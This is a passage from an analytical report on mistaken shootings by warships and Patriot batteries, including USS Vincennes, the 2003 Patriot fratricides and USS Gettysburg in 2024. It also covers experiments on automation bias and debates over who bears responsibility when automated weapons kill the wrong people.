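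*Vincennes* broadcast warnings, and the crew took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility. The ship sent many of them on a military frequency, though ships arriving in the Gulf had been briefed that commercial aircraft wouldn't answer on it. The rest went out on the civil emergency frequency, addressed to an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening. He also found that American ships' warnings did not make clear which aircraft they meant. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous, as on 8 June, when a British Airways pilot turned as an American ship directed and nearly hit another airliner.

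#### What the investigators blamed

Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by the crew. He blamed the lack of time, the distraction of the surface battle, stress, and Iran's decision to let an airliner fly near the fighting. Crowe went further and assigned the principal responsibility to Iran for starting the gunfight. The findings also record that *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, held its own inquiry and also concluded that the crew had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft with hostile intentions. It called for better coordination between warships and civil air traffic control.

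The American reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, silent and unidentified. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the information in his computer.

The sequence of events gives Crist some support. At 20 miles the captain already believed he was facing a silent F-14 from a military airfield, but he held his fire. By the time he turned the key, the main changes were the reported descent and the shorter distance. Either could have led him to fire, and because they came together, their effects can't be separated using the record.

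All three called for changes to equipment or training. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, a way to make the IFF panel follow the selected aircraft, and exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners. Crowe added that the screens might show the word "ascending" or "descending".

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a land-based air defence system with its own radar and missile launchers. Its mistakes matter to navies because software misclassified friendly aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. A Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the fighter's pilot bombed the radar.

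The British aircraft was a Tornado with a crew of two. The American one was a navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* lists among the dead. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reports in its public summary that Patriot classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the other as a ballistic missile.

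The battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. A British military inquiry found that the aircraft was heading towards the battery, gave no IFF reply, and had a flight path that met the software's criteria for such a missile. The battery's crew saw the resulting symbol and believed that they were the target. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence. The inquiry thought that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed. It also criticised the criteria as too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just those that Iraq might have had.

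The F/A-18 seems to have been shot down with less human involvement. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, has written that the system was set to fire automatically when an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, and that it fired without a further order. If so, the officer in effect authorised a launch while intending only to prepare for one.

The Defense Science Board cautions that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identifies three general failings. The military identification friend or foe (IFF) mode performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems did not share and match their tracks in the way people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating method was "largely automatic", and crews were trained to trust the software.

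That last arrangement was designed for heavy missile attacks. In 30 days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Friendly aircraft therefore accounted for two of eleven engagements, or 18 per cent. That rate is closer to what a crew needs to know when the screen shows an incoming missile than the rate per sortie, which was one in 20,500 and would look excellent in a test report.

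Even the first figure understates how often the software may have been wrong, because it includes only mistakes that ended in a shot. The Defense Science Board notes that about 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. For illustration, two million observations with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake each time would produce an average of two fatal mistakes.

The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible. SpaceNews summarised this as a finding that the Patriots had too much autonomy. That summary is fair, though the panel also called Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success and accepted that the system would need to operate largely automatically under heavy attack.

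### USS *Gettysburg*, 22 December 2024

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* ran air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December, local time, the cruiser's crew fired at an F/A-18 that was approaching the carrier to land. The jet's two crew members watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18, whose pilot had switched on his afterburners and had a hand on the ejection handle. *Gettysburg*'s crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times.

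The crew thought they were fighting off an attack, and the Houthis had in fact attacked the carrier group, sooner than the crew expected. The group had struck Houthi targets in Yemen hours earlier. A US official told TWZ at the time that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

*Gettysburg* had a poor sensor picture. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the navy's investigation, reports that the ship had reduced her radar coverage until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could land. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The ship had repeatedly lost the Link 16 data link, which was down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system sometimes displayed old replies, left out replies in the newest military mode, or failed to match replies to tracks from the wider sensor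 network.

The screens labeled the two friendly jets "unknown", and the crew identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system wasn't working, and they believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. A missing IFF reply is weak evidence when the equipment is faulty, and the crew would have had some reason to question it if they had thought friendly aircraft were still in the air.

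*Gettysburg* had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. She had rejoined it three days before and had no part in planning that day's strikes. When the group switched some of its strike aircraft to defending the ships, the change surprised her captain, who raised his concern with his superiors.

The captain decided to fire, so a human was again in the loop. The correction came from outside his ship. At 23:25 GMT, the carrier group's military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the group's battle watch captain still gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left within about a minute, so an immediate order might at best have prevented the second launch, and the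 delay was more dangerous for the third aircraft.

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. They wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The navy removed him from command about a month later.

The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shooting to too little training together, a lack of cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which means people speaking up when a senior officer is making a mistake. It doesn't mention the equipment, so someone who read only the summary would think the failure was almost entirely human. However, a navy official told reporters that the IFF fault was not confined to cruisers,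 and TWZ reports that the navy has since invested more than $55 million in correcting Aegis deficiencies.

#### The frigate *Hessen*

Ten months earlier, in February 2024, the crew of the German frigate *Hessen* had made a similar mistake in the same sea, firing two missiles at a drone that turned out to be an American MQ-9 Reaper. Both missed, reportedly because of technical faults in the missiles. The German defence ministry said that the crew had first asked allied forces about the drone and that none had recognised it as theirs. The check was sensible, but the crew took the lack of a claim as evidence that the drone was not an ally's, and the allies who replied may not have known about every American drone in the area.

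### Would more or less automation have helped?

Nobody can rerun these events with different equipment, so any answer is an inference from the records. The answer also depends on which job the machine takes over.

Whether an automatic *Vincennes* would have spared the airliner depends on its firing rule. The hypothetical rule in the first section applies only to tracks closing faster than 200 m/s. The airliner was flying at 383 knots (197 m/s), so it would have narrowly escaped, but at the 445 knots (229 m/s) that the crew reported, it would not have. A rule requiring a descent would have spared it by a wider margin, because the computer had its altitude right. But a rule based on the orders then in force, such as "engage anything from Iran that keeps closing and ignores warnings", could have made the ship fire at 20 miles, where the captain waited.

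Automatic fire probably would not have helped *Gettysburg*. The software would have used the same faulty IFF data, and if it had fired at every track labelled as an incoming missile, it might have hit the third aircraft too.

Less automation is a more popular remedy, and it is probably the right one for the F/A-18 over Iraq. If Scharre's account is correct, requiring a separate order to fire would have given somebody a chance to refuse. But in the *Vincennes*, Tornado and *Gettysburg* shootings, the approval step that many people want to guarantee was already there. A person decided to fire in each case, and did so because they misunderstood the situation. Defense Science Board members seem to have recognized this problem, since they asked for new displays and training as well as more control.

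Software might have helped most by checking the crew's beliefs before a launch. When the captain of *Vincennes* turned his key, the system could have shown him "climbing, 12,400 ft, Mode III only", because the computer held all the necessary data. He could have read that in two or three seconds, and the missiles took another 17 seconds to leave. The check would have removed two false reasons for firing, that the aircraft was descending and that it was transmitting a military code. It would not have identified the aircraft, and Crowe's objection still applies, because an attacker can climb and use a civil code.

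The same line on *Gettysburg* would have been useless or worse, because it would have repeated the bad data and made it look authoritative. That crew needed a warning that the IFF system itself was unreliable, and a count of friendly aircraft still in the air. The carrier knew how many had taken off and how many had landed, and a difference of two or three would have contradicted the belief that everyone was back. Such a count requires no new sensor, but somebody has to keep it and send it, and the data link that would normally carry it was among the systems that kept failing.

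Showing uncertainty on the display would have meant something different in each case:

- On *Vincennes*, it would have marked the Mode II code as a single reply that the system had not tied to the track.
- At the Tornado's battery, it would have shown that "anti-radiation missile" rested on a flight path and a missing IFF reply, with no confirmation from any other radar.
- On *Gettysburg*, it would have put the state of the IFF equipment next to the word "unknown".

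The Patriot crew might have held fire and spared the Tornado if the display had shown them those doubts. But the same doubts might have led them to hold fire against a real anti-radiation missile and be killed. The display would be worth having if it led the crew to use some of their minute to call another unit, though a battery with poor communications may have nobody to call. The next section covers experiments on whether people under pressure even read such warnings.

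Sharing more data would have helped the Patriot crews and probably *Gettysburg*. The *Vincennes* case is a reason for some caution about sharing, because the ship's data link brought in the second aircraft under the airliner's old track number. A simple rule against reusing a track number until everyone has had time to forget it would remove that risk.

There were fewer independent opinions than there seemed to be. On *Vincennes*, four people supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but they shared voice circuits, and the headquarters that agreed to the shot relied entirely on the ship's report. The people best placed to object were on *Sides*, where they had their own radar and no gun battle to distract them. In the Red Sea, the person best placed to object was a lawyer looking at another display. A navy could require a second ship, when time allows, to give its own identification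 before hearing the first ship's. *Vincennes* had perhaps three minutes in which to ask. The rule would have to exempt missiles that have just crossed the horizon, because they leave no time for a second identification.

Investigators study failures, so these cases can't show how often crews and software get it right. In the month before the airliner was shot down, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to commercial flights. Most were to military aircraft, so crews may have learned to expect them. Navies have the recordings to study encounters that ended without a shot, including those where somebody corrected a wrong label in time. Such a study would show more about which safeguards work.

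## Whether people catch a machine's errors

Investigations of mistaken shootings cover errors that nobody corrected in time. Experiments can also count the errors people do correct, and can compare people who have a machine's help with people who work without it. They show that people often miss the errors of a mostly reliable machine, even when the right answer is on the same screen, which weakens the case for relying on a human check.

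Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. It can lead a crew to make what researchers call a commission error, such as firing at a friendly jet because the screen labels it a missile, or an omission error, such as overlooking a real missile because no alarm sounded.

### Why watching is hard

If the software mislabels one contact in 1,000 and an operator checks 50 contacts on each watch, the operator will encounter an error about once in 20 watches. On the other 19, checking carefully gives the same result as not checking, so the operator gets little practice at spotting errors and little reward for looking.

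A more accurate machine can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate machine may still be worth having. If its error rate falls from 2 to 1 per cent while the share of errors that people catch falls from 60 to 35 per cent, uncaught errors fall from 0.8 to 0.65 per cent of all labels.

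People who know a system well can still stop paying attention to it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that Tesla's president tested the company's driver-assistance software in 2016 and admitted that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. The study also describes a problem in aviation that develops more slowly. Automation has made flying much safer, but it gives pilots fewer chances to take over in complicated situations, so they may do it badly when they have to. An operator who never identifies a track by hand may have the same difficulty when the software fails.

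False alarms have the opposite effect. A crew can come to distrust its alarms during the same watch in which it trusts the labels on its screens too much. Suppose a ship has one false missile alarm per watch and meets one real missile in 270 watches. Only one alarm in 271 is real, and the operator soon learns to ignore them. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation therapy machine that halted so often, with obscure error messages, that its operators got used to restarting it dozens or hundreds of times a day. One of them restarted it during a real malfunction and gave a patient repeated overdoses. The operator on *Stark* who had turned off an audible alarm was reacting to the same kind of nuisance.

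### Students and pilots in simulators

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on whether people catch a machine's errors in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had a program that announced each event and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the program could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

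Of 100 events, the program did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The averages come from Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*.

| | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly, of 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed, of 6 | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 (65%) | none given |
| All events handled correctly, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

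The program improved the total score but also caused new errors. Students with the program handled about 11 more of the ordinary events correctly than students without it, and about 6 fewer of the 12 events where it failed. If a mistake at one of those 12 events were about twice as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the program. In a combat information centre, a single mistake can do far more harm than that.

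The students estimated that the program announced events 81 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Yet most of them followed most of its wrong instructions, so doubting a machine in general evidently does not ensure that people check its individual instructions. Students who felt that the program had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots did no better in a related test. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The test had no group without the message system, so it can't show how many pilots would have made the mistake unaided. In a separate study reported by Aviation Today, 75 per cent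 of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those using paper checklists.

### What 99 per cent agreement hides

A navy might say that its operators check every label and agree with the software 99 per cent of the time. Suppose the software labels 10,000 contacts and gets 100 wrong. Two reviewers each override 100 labels, so both agree with the software 99 per cent of the time.

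| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels corrected | 90 | 5 |
| Correct labels changed to wrong ones | 10 | 95 |
| Errors left after review | 20 | 190 |

Reviewer A removes four-fifths of the errors, while reviewer B nearly doubles their number. A third reviewer who approved everything would agree with the machine 100 per cent of the time and leave all 100 errors in place.

In symbols, if the software is wrong with probability *e*, the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct labels, the error rate after review is

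*e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

Review therefore helps only if *ce* is larger than *f*(1 − *e*). If *e* is 1 per cent and *c* is 35 per cent, the share of wrong instructions that Skitka's students did not follow, the reviewer has to override fewer than about one in 280 correct labels for review to help.

A navy needs to measure *c* separately for airliners labelled hostile and for missiles labelled harmless. Too few errors occur in ordinary service to measure it, but trainers can plant known errors in an exercise. A crew that catches all of 30 independent planted errors probably misses fewer than 10 per cent of such errors, by the rule for clean trials in the section on testing. The crew may miss more in service, because people look harder once they realise that an exercise is full of mistakes.

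### Missile planners, the public and cadets

Fewer experiments use military tasks. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people planning missile strikes would rely more on automation when they were short of time. Under time pressure, the planners consulted it significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. Consulting a tool more often is not in itself an error, and may be sensible when there is too much to work out by hand. Earlier tests of a simple aid for redirecting Tomahawk missiles gave more cause for concern, because they revealed a potential for automation bias and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

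*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024) describes a much larger experiment, run in 2022 with members of the public. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

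People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures don't show who relied on the AI too much, because much of the advice was correct and changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

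In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the 2022 survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time, and the survey group 18.2 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). The survey group hardly distinguished between the two.

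This is encouraging, but the cause is unclear. Training may explain it, but the cadets also changed their answers less often regardless of the advice, all came from one country, and took the test three years later, after AI tools had become familiar.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably doesn't measure distrust, because it seems to include trials in which a person already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, which makes roughly 1,580 trials with advice. The analysis covers 1,592, about the same number.

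The survey experiments used scripted advice, so no participant worked with a real AI system. They also couldn't produce omission errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The cadet study is recent and uses future officers, but its conditions differ greatly from those of a warship's crew using current software while handling several other tasks and facing an incoming missile.

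### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that an organisation can build automation bias into the way it works. They compare the US Army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis, which offers very similar settings, from manual identification to supervised automatic fire.

The army's written guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics said that its training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 mistakes, Patriot only recommended targets, and a person confirmed the wrong one. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, warned in a 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that experience with near-autonomous air defence had not all been positive. Breaking Defense quotes him arguing that an automated system with a badly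 trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The navy, by contrast, had several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they could do so manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might not be working properly. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita call this a bias towards the human. They present *Vincennes* as an example of the kind of accident this bias can cause. In their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew failed to recognise the information.

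The investigation doesn't support the account that people overruled a machine that had the answer. The computer never labelled the aircraft civilian, and the crew's mistake began with a sailor who believed his IFF panel. The crew relied too much on one machine reading and too little on others. The manual came out three years after the shooting, so it isn't evidence of how that crew had trained.

A later error provides a harder test. The comparison came out in November 2024, and *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter the following month. If the navy had taught its crews to be sceptical of their equipment, this crew should have questioned a missing IFF reply. Instead, the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was faulty. The 1991 manual hints at how this can happen. After warning that the equipment may be faulty, it tells sailors to get more aircraft to look at the contact,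 but adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that follows this rule treats an equipment fault as a sign of hostility, however sceptical it is meant to be. (The navy may have changed the rule since.)

The organisational explanation fits Patriot better, because the default setting and the training were in place before the errors and the Defense Science Board also blamed them. Even for Patriot, the explanation rests on a few accidents. There are no error rates for the two services, and the threats they were defending against differed greatly. The explanation gives the army good reason to change its training, but it is no evidence that a preference for human decisions prevents navy crews from trusting bad data.

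Montgomery points out that both services expect people to trust human judgement over the machine in peacetime, but in war a crew may have to trust the machine to survive. A ship can go from peace to war in minutes, which is too little time for its crew to retrain.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A display should probably show a contradicting reading next to the computer's recommendation, where an operator can't easily miss it. In another of Skitka's studies, 70 students read about an aircraft whose computer and gauges disagreed over which engine to shut down. The researchers stated how reliable each source was and varied the figures over 18 choices. Most students picked the more reliable source, with no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator went wrong because they did not check the gauges, not because they read them and preferred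 the computer's answer. But the students who read about the aircraft had no joystick to manage, and a busy operator might not read the comparison.

The US Navy tried something similar after *Vincennes*. Its research programme Tactical Decision Making Under Stress studied how teams in the combat information centre make decisions from ambiguous data with little time. It developed a prototype display that set out the evidence for and against each explanation of a track, and training in which team members learned to correct one another. Investigators found that this kind of correction was missing aboard *Gettysburg* in 2024. That crew also had faulty IFF data. The display would have drawn on the same data, so it would not have solved that problem unless somebody had also shown the crew the state of the equipment.

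Written explanations have weaker support. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, favours designs that make people check an answer independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation also gives the operator more to read from the same source, and may make that source's errors more convincing.

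Asking operators for their judgement before showing them the software's would preserve an independent opinion. Horowitz and Kahn's participants always answered before they saw the advice, and most kept their answer. The experiment doesn't show whether this order helped, because no participants saw the advice first. The method takes time, but an operator could record an identification as soon as a track appears, and the software could raise an alert only if its own identification differed. The navy would also get a record of which identifications were right, which it needs to calculate *c*.

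Training reduced one kind of error in Skitka's second study, which tested 144 students, alone or in pairs, on the simulator, with six chances to make each kind of error. Students with normal instructions followed 3.84 wrong instructions on average. Those who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59, about a third fewer. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did printing "Verify" beside each one. None of the training reduced omission errors. This makes sense, because an operator can check a wrong instruction but gets no sign that an alert is missing. The study did not try exercises in which the software sometimes fails to flag a real threat, which would train people to handle missing alerts.

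A second watchstander may not reduce errors, since pairs in the same study made as many as students working alone. Two people who each catch 60 per cent of errors will together catch 84 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) if their misses are independent, but only 60 per cent if they miss the same ones. The pairs shared one screen, and the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so the study is a poor guide to a well-designed second post. Skitka cites another experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as people working alone. A second person is more likely to help if given a separate display and a separate duty, such as keeping count of friendly aircraft, than if assigned to watch the same label.

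Slower defaults, such as a pause before the operator can approve a shot, have the least direct evidence. The failure of the "Verify" prompt and the habits of the radiation machine's operators suggest that a pause or an extra key press soon becomes routine. A better default might make the operator check the display, for example by entering whether the aircraft is climbing or descending before the approval key works. If the aircraft is minutes away, the delay would matter very little. Against a fast missile that has just crossed the horizon, it could use up most of the ten seconds available, so the navy would have to exempt such tracks. That exemption would depend on the software identifying the missile correctly.

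## Who is responsible when an automated weapon kills the wrong people

Suppose a captain expects a missile attack and switches on a doctrine statement that makes the ship automatically fire at fast, approaching tracks that send no friendly IFF reply. Ten minutes later the software labels an airliner as a missile, and the ship shoots it down before anyone on watch understands what is happening. The engineers didn't foresee this error, the captain didn't choose this target, and punishing software is pointless. Some philosophers conclude that nobody would be responsible for the deaths, so navies should not use such weapons.

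### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, described the problem in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. If the machine learns, he argued, neither of them can predict its behaviour, so blaming them is unfair. Society must then give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons:

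1. A weapon is wrong to use if there is typically nobody whom others can justly hold responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because they could not predict or control what the weapon did.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon chose the target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Using the weapon is therefore wrong.

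Sparrow bases the demand for a responsible person on respect for the people killed, and adds that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. He allows for accidents, so one freak event would not rule out a weapon.

Sparrow's premise that programmers can't be held responsible is weak for a ship that follows written rules. He argues that if the makers warned the navy that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, the navy accepted that risk by using it. But this only moves the responsibility to the navy. He also argues that a system that learns may do things its makers never intended, much as grown children do things their parents aren't responsible for, but a doctrine statement doesn't learn. The case is harder for a learned classifier, because its engineers may be unable to predict which airliner it will mislabel. But they can measure how often it mislabels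 climbing airliners, and they are to blame if they don't try.

Sparrow does not apply the premise about commanders to existing weapons. He compares them to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will miss its target and is responsible for any deaths that result. By that standard, the captain in the example is responsible. Sparrow's argument is about future machines that choose their own ends. His main example is an aircraft that knows enemy soldiers are surrendering and bombs them anyway, for reasons of its own.

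Hardly anyone disputes that the machine itself can't be held responsible, at least for software like this. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and a navy can delete a program without making it suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

So the full argument doesn't rule out Aegis or Phalanx, but one of Sparrow's examples also applies to ordinary decision support. He describes a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to turn radar data into icons marked friend or foe, and asks whether anyone can still hold the pilot responsible for the shot if the icon is wrong. An officer who approves an engagement because of a wrong label is in the same position, so keeping a human in the loop doesn't by itself close the responsibility gap.

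### Answering for the decision to delegate

A common reply is that the captain is responsible for choosing to let the machine decide. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend this with Sparrow's own comparison between robots and child soldiers, who can act for themselves but can't bear full responsibility. They point out that when a militia arms children, the adults who armed them are clearly responsible. Likewise, someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and lets them drive alone is negligent, even if the learner is almost competent.

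A captain can be accountable for delegating a decision to an automated weapon without being to blame for every death that follows. If the captain limited the weapon to a small area and a short period, and a hidden fault made the system mislabel its target, punishing the captain for 200 deaths would be unjust. Sparrow sees this as a dilemma in which navies must be unfair to either the victims or the officer.

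Simpson and Müller try to avoid a gap in responsibility by treating a weapon like a bridge. Officials set the standard of reliability, engineers build to it, and drivers obey the weight limit. The driver is to blame if a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for 5 tons, and the engineer is to blame if the bridge falls because he put too much sand in the concrete. If rain expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have been a waste of money. A warship captain who took a system tested only over open ocean into a strait full of climbing airliners would resemble the truck driver.

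Simpson and Müller accept that this leaves some deaths for which nobody is blameworthy. But they require the weapon to put civilians at less risk than human forces would, and to keep that risk as low as the technology allows. They also reject trading one group's safety for another's. In an example they take from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 deaths. Another leaves only 11, but raises the risk to a million people fivefold. They consider the second policy objectionable even though it saves more lives.

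Suppose warship crews would wrongly shoot down two of every million airliners that pass, and automatic fire would shoot down three but save many sailors (the figures are invented). Automatic fire could be justified under the break-even formula in the section on weapon assignment, which adds everyone's losses together, but not under Simpson and Müller's rule. A gun that fires only at missiles could meet their rule, while automatic fire at aircraft would have to be better than a human crew at telling airliners from hostile aircraft.

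The scheme depends on somebody knowing both error rates, but Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. The scheme also depends on an inspector who is willing to refuse approval. A bridge is usually inspected by a public official who doesn't own it, but the department that wants a weapon for a warship may also judge whether that weapon is safe enough.

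Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". If an admiral did this for every automatic engagement by a class of ships, relatives of the people killed would know whom to ask about the deaths, and the admiral would have a strong reason to demand good tests. This also seems less unfair than blaming a captain who did not expect to be held responsible, since the admiral agreed to it.

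Agreeing in advance to take responsibility for an automated weapon works better for some kinds of responsibility than for others. An admiral who signs such an agreement can promise to explain a shooting publicly and resign over it. But nobody becomes guilty of a crime by volunteering, and a court that convicted the admiral for a fault an engineer had concealed would be punishing the wrong person. The admiral's signature could even protect the engineer if investigators stopped once they had someone to blame.

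Another reply is that wars fought only by humans have the same gap. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller made this point in 2023, and Bo is answering him. If a soldier attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank, nobody has committed a crime, even if the vehicle was full of civilians. Heller concludes that the gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger. The *Vincennes* shooting supports his argument, since a person made the decision and no court convicted anyone.

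Bo replies that the gap's existence is no reason to accept it. She also thinks the comparison between human and machine errors is misleading, because the two usually occur together. A programmer's assumption shapes the label, which shapes the officer's decision. She cites work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how each participant in a strike can blame somebody else. On a ship, the engineer could say that the software met its specification, the operator could say that the screen showed "hostile", and the captain could say that the operator reported a hostile target.

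Heller's reply refutes the claim that only automation leaves deaths for which no one can be blamed. Automation could still widen this responsibility gap, and Bo gives a good reason to expect that it will, since each added layer is something else people can blame.

### What a criminal court would need to prove

Whether the captain in the example committed a crime depends largely on the captain's state of mind. Suppose an airliner occasionally fits the statement, as in the earlier example. Lawyers would distinguish between four captains:

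- One who wants to shoot down an airliner acts with intent.
- One who doesn't want to, but is practically certain that it will happen, acts with knowledge.
- One who learns that a month of automatic fire carries a 14 per cent chance of hitting an airliner, and leaves it on for no good reason, is reckless.
- One who never asks about air traffic, when any competent captain would, is negligent.

A captain who checks the traffic and turns the statement on for two hours during an expected attack, at a risk of 0.04 per cent, is probably none of these.

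Crootof (2016) argues in *War Torts* that an autonomous weapon could shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody would be criminally liable under existing international law. War crimes require a wilful act, which means intent or, for some violations, recklessness. Bo expects courts to pay more attention to whether the accused could foresee the risk. That would cover the reckless captain, but an honest mistake would still not be a war crime.

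Prosecutors would also have to show that the accused carried out the attack, and Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who doubts whether an attack caused by a software failure counts as the user's act. They would then have to show that the accused caused the deaths, perhaps through a choice about training data made two years earlier on another continent. Bo expects more cases about failing to supervise or stop a weapon. Such a charge would be fair against a watch officer who had four minutes to act and ignored the screen, but unreasonable against one who had two seconds. Bo wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

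Command responsibility doesn't require proof that a commander intended a crime. He can be guilty without ordering it or even knowing about it, if he should have known. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the doctrine to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a tribunal held liable for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops. The doctrine is hard to apply to automated weapons because it normally requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and software can't form the intent to commit one.

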